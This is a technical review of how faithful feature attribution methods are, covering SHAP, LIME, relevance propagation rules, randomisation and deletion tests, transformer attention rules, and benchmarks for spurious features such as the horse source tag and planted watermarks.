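When two features carry nearly the same information, a model may come to rely on either one by chance. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim to prove that when features are strongly correlated (collinear), no feature ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features.

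The core proof starts with two about equally good models that training can produce, one relying more on feature A and the other on feature B. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves A and B unranked.

This argument is valid, but it follows almost directly from the assumption that training produces such pairs of models. The more substantial claims are about how often this happens and how large the effect is. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of small decision trees, they derive that the favoured feature of a correlated pair gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.8 the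 ratio is about 2.8.

The paper is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. Its title page names no journal or conference, so it may not have been peer reviewed. Caraker and colleagues checked the mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and found two inconsistencies in their own axioms in the process. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models. One axiom, that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it, holds only approximately in practice. The survey of datasets relies on ordinary experiments and needs independent replication.

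The result also concerns global importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many cases, and it compares different models. It does not show that an attribution for one prediction of one fixed model is unreliable. If retraining changes the lender's model from min(1, x1 + x2) to min(1, x3 + x2), the model now uses postcodes instead of incomes, and an accurate attribution should change too.

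Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their scores, which produces ties between interchangeable features. For the lender's two models, the average interventional scores are 1/16 for income, 1/8 for the guarantor and 1/16 for the postcode. These averages summarise what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a bank that has not yet chosen a model. But they describe neither model, and an applicant's score comes from only one. The preprint goes too far when it calls the result of a SHAP-based discrimination audit a coin flip. Chance may decide which model the lender ends up with, but an auditor can still examine that model to find out whether it uses the postcode.

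## Whether the scores follow what the network computes

An auditor can check an attribution for a function as simple as min(1, x1 + x2) by hand, but has to check one for a network with millions of weights indirectly. The two main ways are to change the network and see whether the attribution changes, and to change the input and see whether the output changes as expected from the scores.

### Randomising the weights

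Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers makes its outputs meaningless, so an explanation of those outputs should change too. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomising image classifiers layer by layer, from the last layer towards the first, and recomputing the heatmaps along the way. They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

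Guided backpropagation failed most clearly. It is a variant of sensitivity analysis that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU unit during the backward pass. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) reports that the method's heatmaps stayed the same when the last layer's weights were random. The last layer turns the network's internal features into class scores, so a method that ignores it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. Plain gradients and gradient times input did better.

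Some of the original results need correcting. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the 2018 code that kept guided backpropagation's heatmaps identical even after the randomisation had reached the early layers. Integrated gradients seemed to fail only because the comparison ignored the signs of the scores. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that it passes when the signs are included. They also cite work in which the same method did well or badly depending on the model and the task.

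Sixt and colleagues extended the test to layer-wise relevance propagation, using 200 images and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With the α = 1, β = 0 rule, the heatmaps stayed almost the same (SSIM close to 1) even when several upper layers were randomized. Sometimes all the scores changed sign, but the pattern remained.

They also tested the rule by keeping the trained network unchanged and changing the class to be explained. For one photograph, the rule gave almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Both heatmaps could be right only if the two class scores depended on the same pixels in the same proportions.

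### Why some rules lose track of the upper layers

The cause is simple arithmetic. Suppose each layer has two units, A and B, and every unit passes all its relevance down in fixed shares. Unit A gives 60 per cent to the A below it and 40 per cent to the B below it. Unit B gives 30 per cent to A and 70 per cent to B. If all the relevance starts at one of the two top units, the share that ends up at A is:

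| Layers passed | Starting at A | Starting at B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.390 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.417 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.430 | 0.428 | 0.002 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3. If A and B at the top stood for "cat" and "dog", the two explanations would be nearly the same after five layers.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. The shares in each layer form a matrix, and propagating relevance through the network multiplies these matrices together. If no entry is negative, then under mild conditions the product approaches a rank-1 matrix, which has the form C = cγᵀ for two lists of numbers c and γ. For any relevance v that starts at the top,

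Cv = (γᵀv) · c

The product γᵀv is a single number, so it can change the size or sign of the whole heatmap but not its pattern, c. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix can only mix these columns, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. With repeated multiplication, the cone narrows to a line, which happened exponentially fast in simulations.

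Negative shares can keep the heatmap from losing information about where the relevance started. Suppose each layer has two units, A and B. Unit A receives contributions of 8 from A and −3 from B in the layer below, so the basic rule passes them 160 per cent and −60 per cent of its relevance. Unit B passes −50 per cent to A and 150 per cent to B. If two heatmaps start with the same total relevance but split it differently between A and B, each layer with these shares multiplies the difference between them by 2.1. Small differences at the top can therefore become very large, which may be one reason such heatmaps look noisy.

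Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close such networks come to this limit. They started with two random sets of relevance values at an upper layer, propagated both down, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they are identical. For the α = 1, β = 0 rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

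| Method | Does the pattern collapse? |
|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, α = 1, β = 0 | Yes, in theory and in practice |
| Relevance propagation, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, in practice |
| Relevance propagation, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably in ResNet-50, less in VGG-16 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | No, because it equals gradient times input |
| DeepLIFT | No |
| Plain slopes, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | No, because they use the gradient itself |
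| LIME, Shapley values | No, because they use only the model's inputs and outputs |

Quantitative input influence also belongs in the last row, since it only runs the model on altered inputs. The experiment did not include the gamma rule, but this rule approaches the α = 1, β = 0 rule as γ grows, so large values of γ should cause the same problem.

DeepLIFT is a propagation method that compares each unit's output with its output for a reference input. It treats positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other as it propagates them back toward the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT collapsed as well, which supports their explanation.

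Combining rules helps only partly. In VGG-16, using the basic rule at the top and the alpha-beta rule below produced heatmaps that responded to randomisation, but the top layers could only make whole regions brighter or darker, without changing the details within them. In ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem even at the level of regions. Another proposed fix subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. This brings out any small difference that remains, but both heatmaps have still lost most of the information from the upper layers.

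Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the defect because nobody knows what the right heatmap is, so users can blame a strange one on the network. The standard image collections also show one kind of object per picture, which hides a method's inability to tell classes apart. The defect may do little harm in some applications. Brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for instance, show signs throughout the brain, and simple local features are enough to detect the disease.

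### When a heatmap should stay the same

Binder and colleagues, most of whom helped develop relevance propagation, accept that randomising a network should affect its explanations. They object to ranking methods by how much the explanations change, for two reasons.

The first concerns SSIM. For two heatmaps A and B, one of its two factors is

(2σAB + C) / (σA² + σB² + C)

where σA² and σB² measure how much the scores vary within each heatmap, σAB measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant. With both variances at 1 and C at 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.50, while a covariance of zero gives 0.005. Two heatmaps of random noise have a covariance close to zero. A method that produced fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result, although it would explain nothing. The slopes of deep networks resemble noise, so sensitivity analysis may owe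 part of its good result to this.

The second reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the computation as it was. The loan model with two ReLU units illustrates this:

f = w1 · ReLU(x1 + x2) + w2 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The trained weights are w1 = 1 and w2 = −1. For the applicant with all three features at 1, the units output 2 and 1. The α = 1, β = 0 rule gives the following scores when other weights replace the trained ones:

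| w1, w2 | Output | Income | Guarantor | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 (trained) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.5, 2 | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 |
| 1, −3 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

The attribution changes only in scale and sign. It would fail the randomisation test, yet it correctly describes all three networks, because each depends equally on income and guarantor and ignores the postcode. Plain slopes have the same pattern, with w1 + w2 for both income and guarantor and zero for the postcode. If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, no choice of upper layers can make the output depend on it.

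Binder and colleagues found something similar in VGG-16 when they randomised everything above layer 12. Areas that had been irrelevant, such as the surface of a lake, stayed irrelevant.

They also prove that strongly active units are likely to remain important under random weights. Suppose a unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, each strong input is at least ten times as large as any weak one, and the weights are random with an average of zero. If the strong inputs have a positive total contribution, the total from the weak inputs exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. This limit rises to 25 per cent when there are a hundred weak inputs for every strong one.

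Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, most of the signal bypassed that layer, so the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. The heatmaps barely changed, which was correct in this case.

These arguments are convincing about the size of the change, but they do not weaken the other evidence against the α = 1, β = 0 rule. The cat and dog heatmaps come from a fully trained network, so incomplete randomisation cannot explain their similarity. The cosine measurements do not use SSIM, and they change only the relevance, not the network. Binder and colleagues recommend using weight randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test of whether the heatmap responds at all.

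In their 2025 work on averaged attributions, Binder and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak response: the limits on alpha-beta scores do not depend on the size of the weights. This is useful for averaging heatmaps but a drawback for finding out what the upper layers contribute.

### Deleting inputs in order

The deletion test leaves the model alone and changes the input. It removes features one after another in the order of their scores and records the output after each step. If the most relevant features go first (MoRF), a good ranking makes the output fall quickly. If the least relevant go first (LeRF), the output should stay high for as long as possible. Averaging the output over all steps gives one number for each order, and many studies report the difference:

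Δ = LeRF − MoRF

A larger Δ is better, and a random ranking scores about zero. Part of the fall in output may occur because an input with missing pieces is unusual. This affects both removal orders, so subtracting one result from the other removes some of the effect.

For the loan applicant with all three features at 1 and a baseline of zero, three rankings give:

| Ranking, most relevant first | Outputs, MoRF | Outputs, LeRF | Δ |
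|---|---|---|---|
| Income, guarantor, postcode | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 |
| Income, postcode, guarantor | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Postcode, income, guarantor | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −1/3 |

A ranking does better on the test if it puts the unused postcode last. Only the order matters, so scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 do as well as scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Leave-one-out scores are zero for all three features, so they provide no order, and breaking the ties at random gives an average Δ of zero. Scores that correctly measure the effect of removing each feature alone can therefore fail a test that removes several features together.

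Samek and colleagues report that when they deleted regions from ImageNet photographs, the classifier's score fell faster if relevance propagation chose the order than if sensitivity analysis did. This is good evidence that propagation is better at finding regions whose removal lowers the score, but weaker evidence that the slopes sensitivity analysis computes are wrong, because a slope predicts the effect of a tiny change and the test makes a large one. For example, deleting a patch of street from the scooter photograph does not test whether adding something there would raise the score.

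### Unfamiliar images and retraining

A photograph with patches missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output may fall because the image is strange and not because it has lost something relevant. Replacing regions with the same regions from a blurred copy reduces this risk, because it removes texture but keeps the colours. Binder and colleagues did this for the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using three networks. Several versions of relevance propagation still clearly outperformed plain slopes, gradient times input and integrated gradients, so propagation's advantage over slopes does not depend on crude replacement.

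Guided backpropagation also outperformed those three methods, although it fails the randomisation test. This is probably because most of these photographs have one main object. Blurring that object lowers the score of the predicted class, so a method that highlights objects will do well even if it cannot distinguish which class they support. The deletion test would be harder with photographs that contain objects from two of the network's classes.

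ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, deals with unfamiliar inputs by retraining. It deletes the highest-ranked features from the data, trains a new model from scratch on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on incomplete images, their unfamiliarity can no longer explain a loss of accuracy. Retraining changed the rankings of attribution methods considerably. Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly under ROAR, both worse than a random ranking of features. They conclude that ROAR cannot distinguish methods that ignore the network's upper layers from methods that do not.

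Retraining also changes what the test measures. In the lender's data the postcode always equals income, so a new model trained without income can use the postcode and give every applicant the same score as the original did. Deleting income and either the guarantor or the postcode leaves the new model with the other one, and the two are equally informative. ROAR would therefore rate the ranking "income, guarantor, postcode" no higher than "income, postcode, guarantor", even though the original model never uses the postcode. Because ROAR measures how much information about the outcome remains in the data, a method that accurately reports what the original model depends on can do badly.

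### Two propagation rules for transformers

AttnLRP and CP-LRP are the two ways of propagating relevance through a transformer's attention layers, and their performance varies by test. AttnLRP's scores can also depend on the order in which a network multiplies values, as they did for x1 · x2 · x3.

You et al. measured how much the order matters in their linear-attention network for handwritten digits. The two versions, one for each order, shared weights and made identical predictions, with 85 per cent accuracy.

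| Method | Correlation between the two versions | Correlation with leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

Two explanations of the same function that correlate at only 0.79 differ substantially. The difference comes entirely from the order of multiplication, which doesn't affect any prediction. Integrated gradients avoids this error because it is implementation invariant, so it gives both versions the same scores. That doesn't make the scores accurate, though, and they tend to be negatively correlated with the leave-one-out scores.

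For a more realistic test, You et al. trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to classify the sentiment of short texts (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB). They calculated leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time so that the other tokens could not attend to it. The table also includes attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and leaves out the rest of the network.

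| Method | SST: agreement with leave-one-out | SST: Δ | IMDB: agreement with leave-one-out | IMDB: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed much more closely with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP did slightly better on the deletion test. Its advantage came from the first half of the test, where removing the tokens it ranked highest lowered the average output to 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP was better at identifying tokens that the model could do without. On IMDB, the two rules agreed with leave-one-out almost equally well, and CP-LRP did better on the deletion test. These results don't show that either rule is better in general.

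Leave-one-out did not perform best on the deletion test on either dataset, and on IMDB its Δ was less than half that of either propagation rule. Long reviews often express the same opinion several times, so removing one word may change little, just as removing only the loan applicant's income changes nothing. You et al. suggest that correlated features in longer texts may also explain why CP-LRP's advantage nearly disappeared on IMDB. Leave-one-out scores measure exactly the effect of removing one token, but they are a poor standard for judging a method meant to show how tokens work together.

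### Errors from the softmax

Weiqiu You and colleagues attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to the step that passes relevance back through the softmax. When a token is masked, the softmax redistributes its attention weight to the remaining tokens. For example, if a token attends equally to three others with values of 1, 2 and 3, the output is their average, 2. If one of the three is masked, the output becomes the average of the other two.

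| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CP-LRP | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| AttnLRP, relevance of the matching score, if all matching scores are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, relevance of the matching score, if all matching scores are 10 | −1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Adding 10 to every matching score leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but it changes AttnLRP's relevance scores from zero to values almost as large as the output. CP-LRP avoids this because it stops at the attention weights. But it wrongly gives the first token a positive score, although masking that token raises the output. This error would not show up in the figures of You et al., which report correlations. Here the correlation between CP-LRP and leave-one-out is 1, because the two sets of scores differ only in scale and by a constant.

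An experiment to locate the problem in BERT replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some layers but not others. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when the replacement was made in the middle and later layers. On SST, changing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10. AttnLRP's treatment could be the better choice in earlier layers, so a combination of the two might do better than either alone.

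BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny compared with current language models. You and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other architectures. Masking a token also gives the model an unfamiliar input, which affects both the leave-one-out scores and the deletion test. You and colleagues suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit when propagating relevance, but have not built such a method.

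### Transformers that read cells

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) applies the deletion test to transformers trained on the gene activity of individual cells. Two of the models, built on the language models Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, take as input a list of a cell's gene names in order of activity. The third, scGPT, takes gene names with their activity levels. Each model's task was to identify the cell type. The AH-rule in the table comes from the same 2022 work as CP-LRP and also treats attention weights as constants.

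| Method | Δ, Pythia-410M | Δ, Gemma2-2B | Δ, scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, AH-rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Relevance propagation, AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random ranking | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Relevance propagation ranked first for all three models, but the better rule varied by model, as it did between SST and IMDB. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore chose the rules for each model by their deletion scores. This is a sensible way to choose a method, but the winning score comes from the same test that selected the rule. Gradient times input had a negative Δ for two models, meaning that removing the genes it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest.

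They also checked relevance directly against a change in the input. Another model, trained on simulated cells, predicts how gene activity responds when an experimenter alters one gene. A separate input specifies the alteration. When they removed this input, the correlation between predicted and true responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035, so the model depends on it. The input's relevance and the resulting changes in the output had a rank correlation of 0.81, ignoring signs. This is closer to a test of causal dependence than a deletion curve is, because it compares the scores with measured effects. However, it covers only one input of one model, and that input was already known to matter.

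The agreement also doesn't show that the scores reflect the underlying biology. In the simulation, the researchers knew which genes regulate which. When they used only a few of these links, as few as a biologist might know, the relevance scores did not match the true network significantly better than they matched randomly rewired versions of it.

### A deletion score that stays at 0.62

A deletion test can also produce a number that is hard to interpret. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on data about malnutrition in Madagascar, with 253 records, 83 features and four levels of severity. They replaced the k highest-ranked features with their averages and calculated a fidelity score:

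Fk = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

| Model and method | 3 features removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

For XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, the score is about 0.62 whether the audit removes three features or all but one. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The model's predictions, they argue, are so close to 0 or 1 that removing any set of features shifts them by a constant fraction, so the score can no longer be used to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

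The audit interprets a fidelity score near 1 as meaning that removing the top features noticeably changes the prediction, but by its formula 1 means that the prediction has not changed at all. LIME's score of 0.984 for the neural network therefore means that removing its top three features changed the output by only 1.6 per cent, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16 per cent. The audit averages fidelity with a measure of stability to produce a "Trust Score", which for this network is higher for LIME (0.812) than for SHAP (0.729), partly because LIME chose features with little effect.

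The same correction changes how the flat line should be interpreted. Removing three features altered XGBoost's output by 38 per cent on average, and removing 79 more did not increase the change. This could happen if the model relied on a few features and both methods had found them, or if replacing almost any three features had the same effect, as the overconfidence explanation implies. The audit cannot separate these explanations because it removed features only from the top of each ranking. Removing the three lowest-ranked features would have separated them, because an unchanged output would have meant that the rankings contained information about the model.

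## Whether attributions reveal a dependence on the wrong feature

A classifier can do well on its test data by relying on something unrelated to its task. If a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays and a general hospital does not, a model may learn to detect the stamp instead of the tumour. Researchers call a model that relies on such a spurious feature a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed able to do sums but was picking up cues from the questioner's body language. The model's accuracy may collapse on X-rays without the stamp, so developers compute attributions partly to find such features beforehand.

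### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used logistic regression and 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

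| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues had created the dependence on snow and seen it in the 60 extra photographs, so they knew about it without LIME. The experiment tested whether the students would notice it. Nearly half had suspected the snow before they saw the explanations, probably because of the classifier's two errors. There was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have lowered their trust in that too.

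Another experiment in the same paper did compare a better model with a worse one, using two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity or atheism. One learned from the original posts, whose headers and author names revealed the topic. The other learned from posts after Ribeiro and colleagues had removed many of these clues. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94 per cent against 88.6) but less accurate on web pages about religion from other sources (57.3 per cent against 69). Online workers, 100 for each version of the experiment, compared explanations of the two classifiers, and most chose the one that did better on the web pages.

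Other workers read the worse classifier's explanations and crossed out words that seemed irrelevant to religion. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, or about 11 minutes of work per classifier, it did much better on the web pages. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful, since the workers never saw the web pages. But it was an easy case, because an email header obviously has nothing to do with religion.

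### The source tag on horse photographs

The best-known spurious feature arose by accident. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns across an image and passes the summary to a linear model. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 per cent.

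Layer-wise relevance propagation gave very different heatmaps for the network and the Fisher vector classifier. The network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was mostly on a line of text in the bottom left corner that named the photograph's source. Lapuschkin and colleagues searched the collection and found similar text on about a fifth of the horse photographs.

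When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier recognised a horse there. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output. Unlike the heatmap, these edits directly show that the Fisher vector classifier's output depended on the tag. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues show this only on example images and do not report how often the tag determined the classification. Most horse photographs had no tag, and for many of them the classifier relied on the hurdles at riding competitions.

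Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, links each to its most similar neighbours, and sorts them into clusters for a person to inspect. The heatmaps for horses formed four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in portrait photographs, and tags in landscape photographs.

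SpRAy also found a problem in the neural network that the researchers had missed when looking through the heatmaps themselves. The network needs square images, so the software had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the edge. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, and the network had learned to use them. Filling the margins differently had a strong effect on its output. This example shows what attributions can add better than the horse tag does, because the developers had introduced the feature themselves without suspecting that it mattered.

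A lack of relevance can also be informative. In a network that played the video game Pinball, the flippers faded from the heatmaps as training went on. Recordings of the games confirmed that the network scored by nudging the table and did not use the flippers. In another game, Breakout, relevance propagation highlighted the tunnel that a trained network digs through a wall of bricks, but sensitivity analysis did not. This difference doesn't prove sensitivity analysis wrong, since nobody altered the tunnel to see whether the output changed.

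*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) claims that, in the extreme case, an explanation can expose a fault like the horse tag from a single test image. One heatmap can raise the suspicion, but Lapuschkin and colleagues had to edit images to confirm it and search the collection to learn why the classifier had come to rely on the tag. Reports of successes also leave out the heatmaps that led to no finding. To measure how often attributions miss a spurious feature or raise a false alarm, researchers need models whose dependence they already know.

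### Planting a dependence

A model may not use a watermark even if it appears on every photograph of one class. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) placed all its birds against the sky and all its dogs in a bamboo forest, and treated the background as the correct explanation. But a network could also have learned what dogs look like. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on these images, it was highly accurate with the animals alone, with the backgrounds alone and with both. The benchmark could therefore have counted a correct heatmap as wrong because it highlighted the dog. The lender's data pose the same problem, because a model trained on them could use income, the postcode or both. Benchmarks with suppressor variables can also penalise correct scores.

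In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou and colleagues made the original photographs uninformative about their labels. They took pairs of similar bird species and kept each photograph's label with probability r, otherwise switching it to the other species. At r = 0.5, the labels are random and the bird's appearance doesn't help predict them. They then picked one of the two species and altered every photograph now labelled as that species, for example by adding a watermark. A model that ignored the alteration would be right half the time on average, and its chance of reaching 95 per cent accuracy on 200 test photographs would be about 10⁻⁴⁴.

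They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks were more than 95 per cent accurate. For these, they calculated how much of the attribution fell in the altered region:

share = (sum of |score| inside the region) / (sum of |score| over the whole image)

The region counts even in unaltered photographs, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence. The five methods tested were SHAP, plain slopes, SmoothGrad, LIME and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. The region's share should be close to 100 per cent, but none of the methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with 40 per cent for a random heatmap.

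The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. LIME can hide a watermark by switching off the patch that contains it, but it can't add one to an image that lacks it. For the same reason, an applicant refused because something was missing from her file could get a misleading explanation. The methods were no better at finding fainter alterations, although developers most need help with faint artefacts.

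Zhou and colleagues also varied r. At r = 0.8, the bird is informative again, so the watermark need not get all the credit. They calculated its fair share as a Shapley value, dividing the gain in accuracy between the two features. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, using the bird alone gives at most 80 per cent, and using the watermark alone gives 100 per cent. The watermark therefore adds 50 points if it is added before the bird and at least 20 if it is added after. The average is at least 35 of the 50 points available, or 70 per cent. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as they should, but its scores for the other alterations did not show this trend.

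The test is strict in two ways. First, a person could notice the artefact even when its share is low. If the region covers 5 per cent of the image and each of its pixels scores 20 times as much as a pixel elsewhere, the region would stand out clearly, but its share would be only 51 per cent. Second, high accuracy shows which feature determines the label, but other features can still affect the score. If a watermark moved a network's score by 10 and the bird's colour moved it by 0.5, the watermark would decide every answer, but an accurate attribution would still assign part of the score to the bird.

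Neither point excuses the methods' poor results on faint or absent artefacts. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it.

### Questions about coloured shapes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests relevance propagation, which Zhou and colleagues left out, on computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the relevance should fall on that sphere. Because the question determines which object matters, a method can't succeed by highlighting whatever is in the middle of the picture.

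The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 more complicated ones. The network answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues measured the share of relevance on the right object (mass accuracy). They also took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object contains, and measured how many of them lay on it (rank accuracy). These are the averages for correctly answered simple questions:

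| Method | Mass accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Plain slopes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Relevance propagation ranked first on all three measures, but the order of the other methods varied. On large objects, plain slopes moved ahead of integrated gradients in mass accuracy.

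Arras and colleagues chose the settings using the benchmark's answers, so the scores show what each method can do with the best settings. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as the baseline but only 0.27 with a black image, which its inventors had used. Relevance propagation performed very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer. Someone explaining a real model would not have the answers and could easily choose poor settings.

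Arras and colleagues also tried ten ways of combining a pixel's three colour scores into one. The method that gave the highest mass accuracy squared the scores, which favours concentrated heatmaps. If each pixel scores 2 in the relevant half of an image and 1 in the other half, squaring raises the relevant half's share of the total from 67 to 80 per cent. The 0.85 for relevance propagation therefore can't be compared with SHAP's 69 per cent in the bird experiment, which used absolute values.

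The version of relevance propagation that performed best used the α = 1, β = 0 rule in the hidden layers. Sixt and colleagues had found that this rule loses almost all information about a network's upper layers. Arras and colleagues suggest that the problem may matter only in networks much deeper than their own, which had 12 layers. That is hard to accept, because Sixt and colleagues measured an almost complete loss with only six layers.

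But both results can be right. The question affects which units are active, and the rule divides relevance according to what those units contributed. A heatmap can therefore highlight the sphere in the question even if it no longer depends on which answer is being explained. Arras and colleagues explained only the answer that the network gave. A harder test would compare the rule's heatmaps for "metal" and "rubber" on the same question.

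The benchmark also relies on the assumption that the network depends mainly on the object in the question. This is reasonable for questions about colour, where the answer appears only on the object, and the scores for those questions were much the same. But a network has to look at other objects to find an object such as the tiny cyan sphere, and it could use shadows to judge shape. Some of the relevance that the benchmark counts as misplaced may therefore be correct. Editing the other objects would show how much the output depends on them, but the benchmark leaves its images unchanged.

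### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, test causal dependence more directly. They designed 50 cartoon bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To measure how much a network depends on the beak, they render the same bird without one and see how far the network's score for its species drops. An attribution method does well if its scores for the five parts correlate with the drops caused by removing each part.

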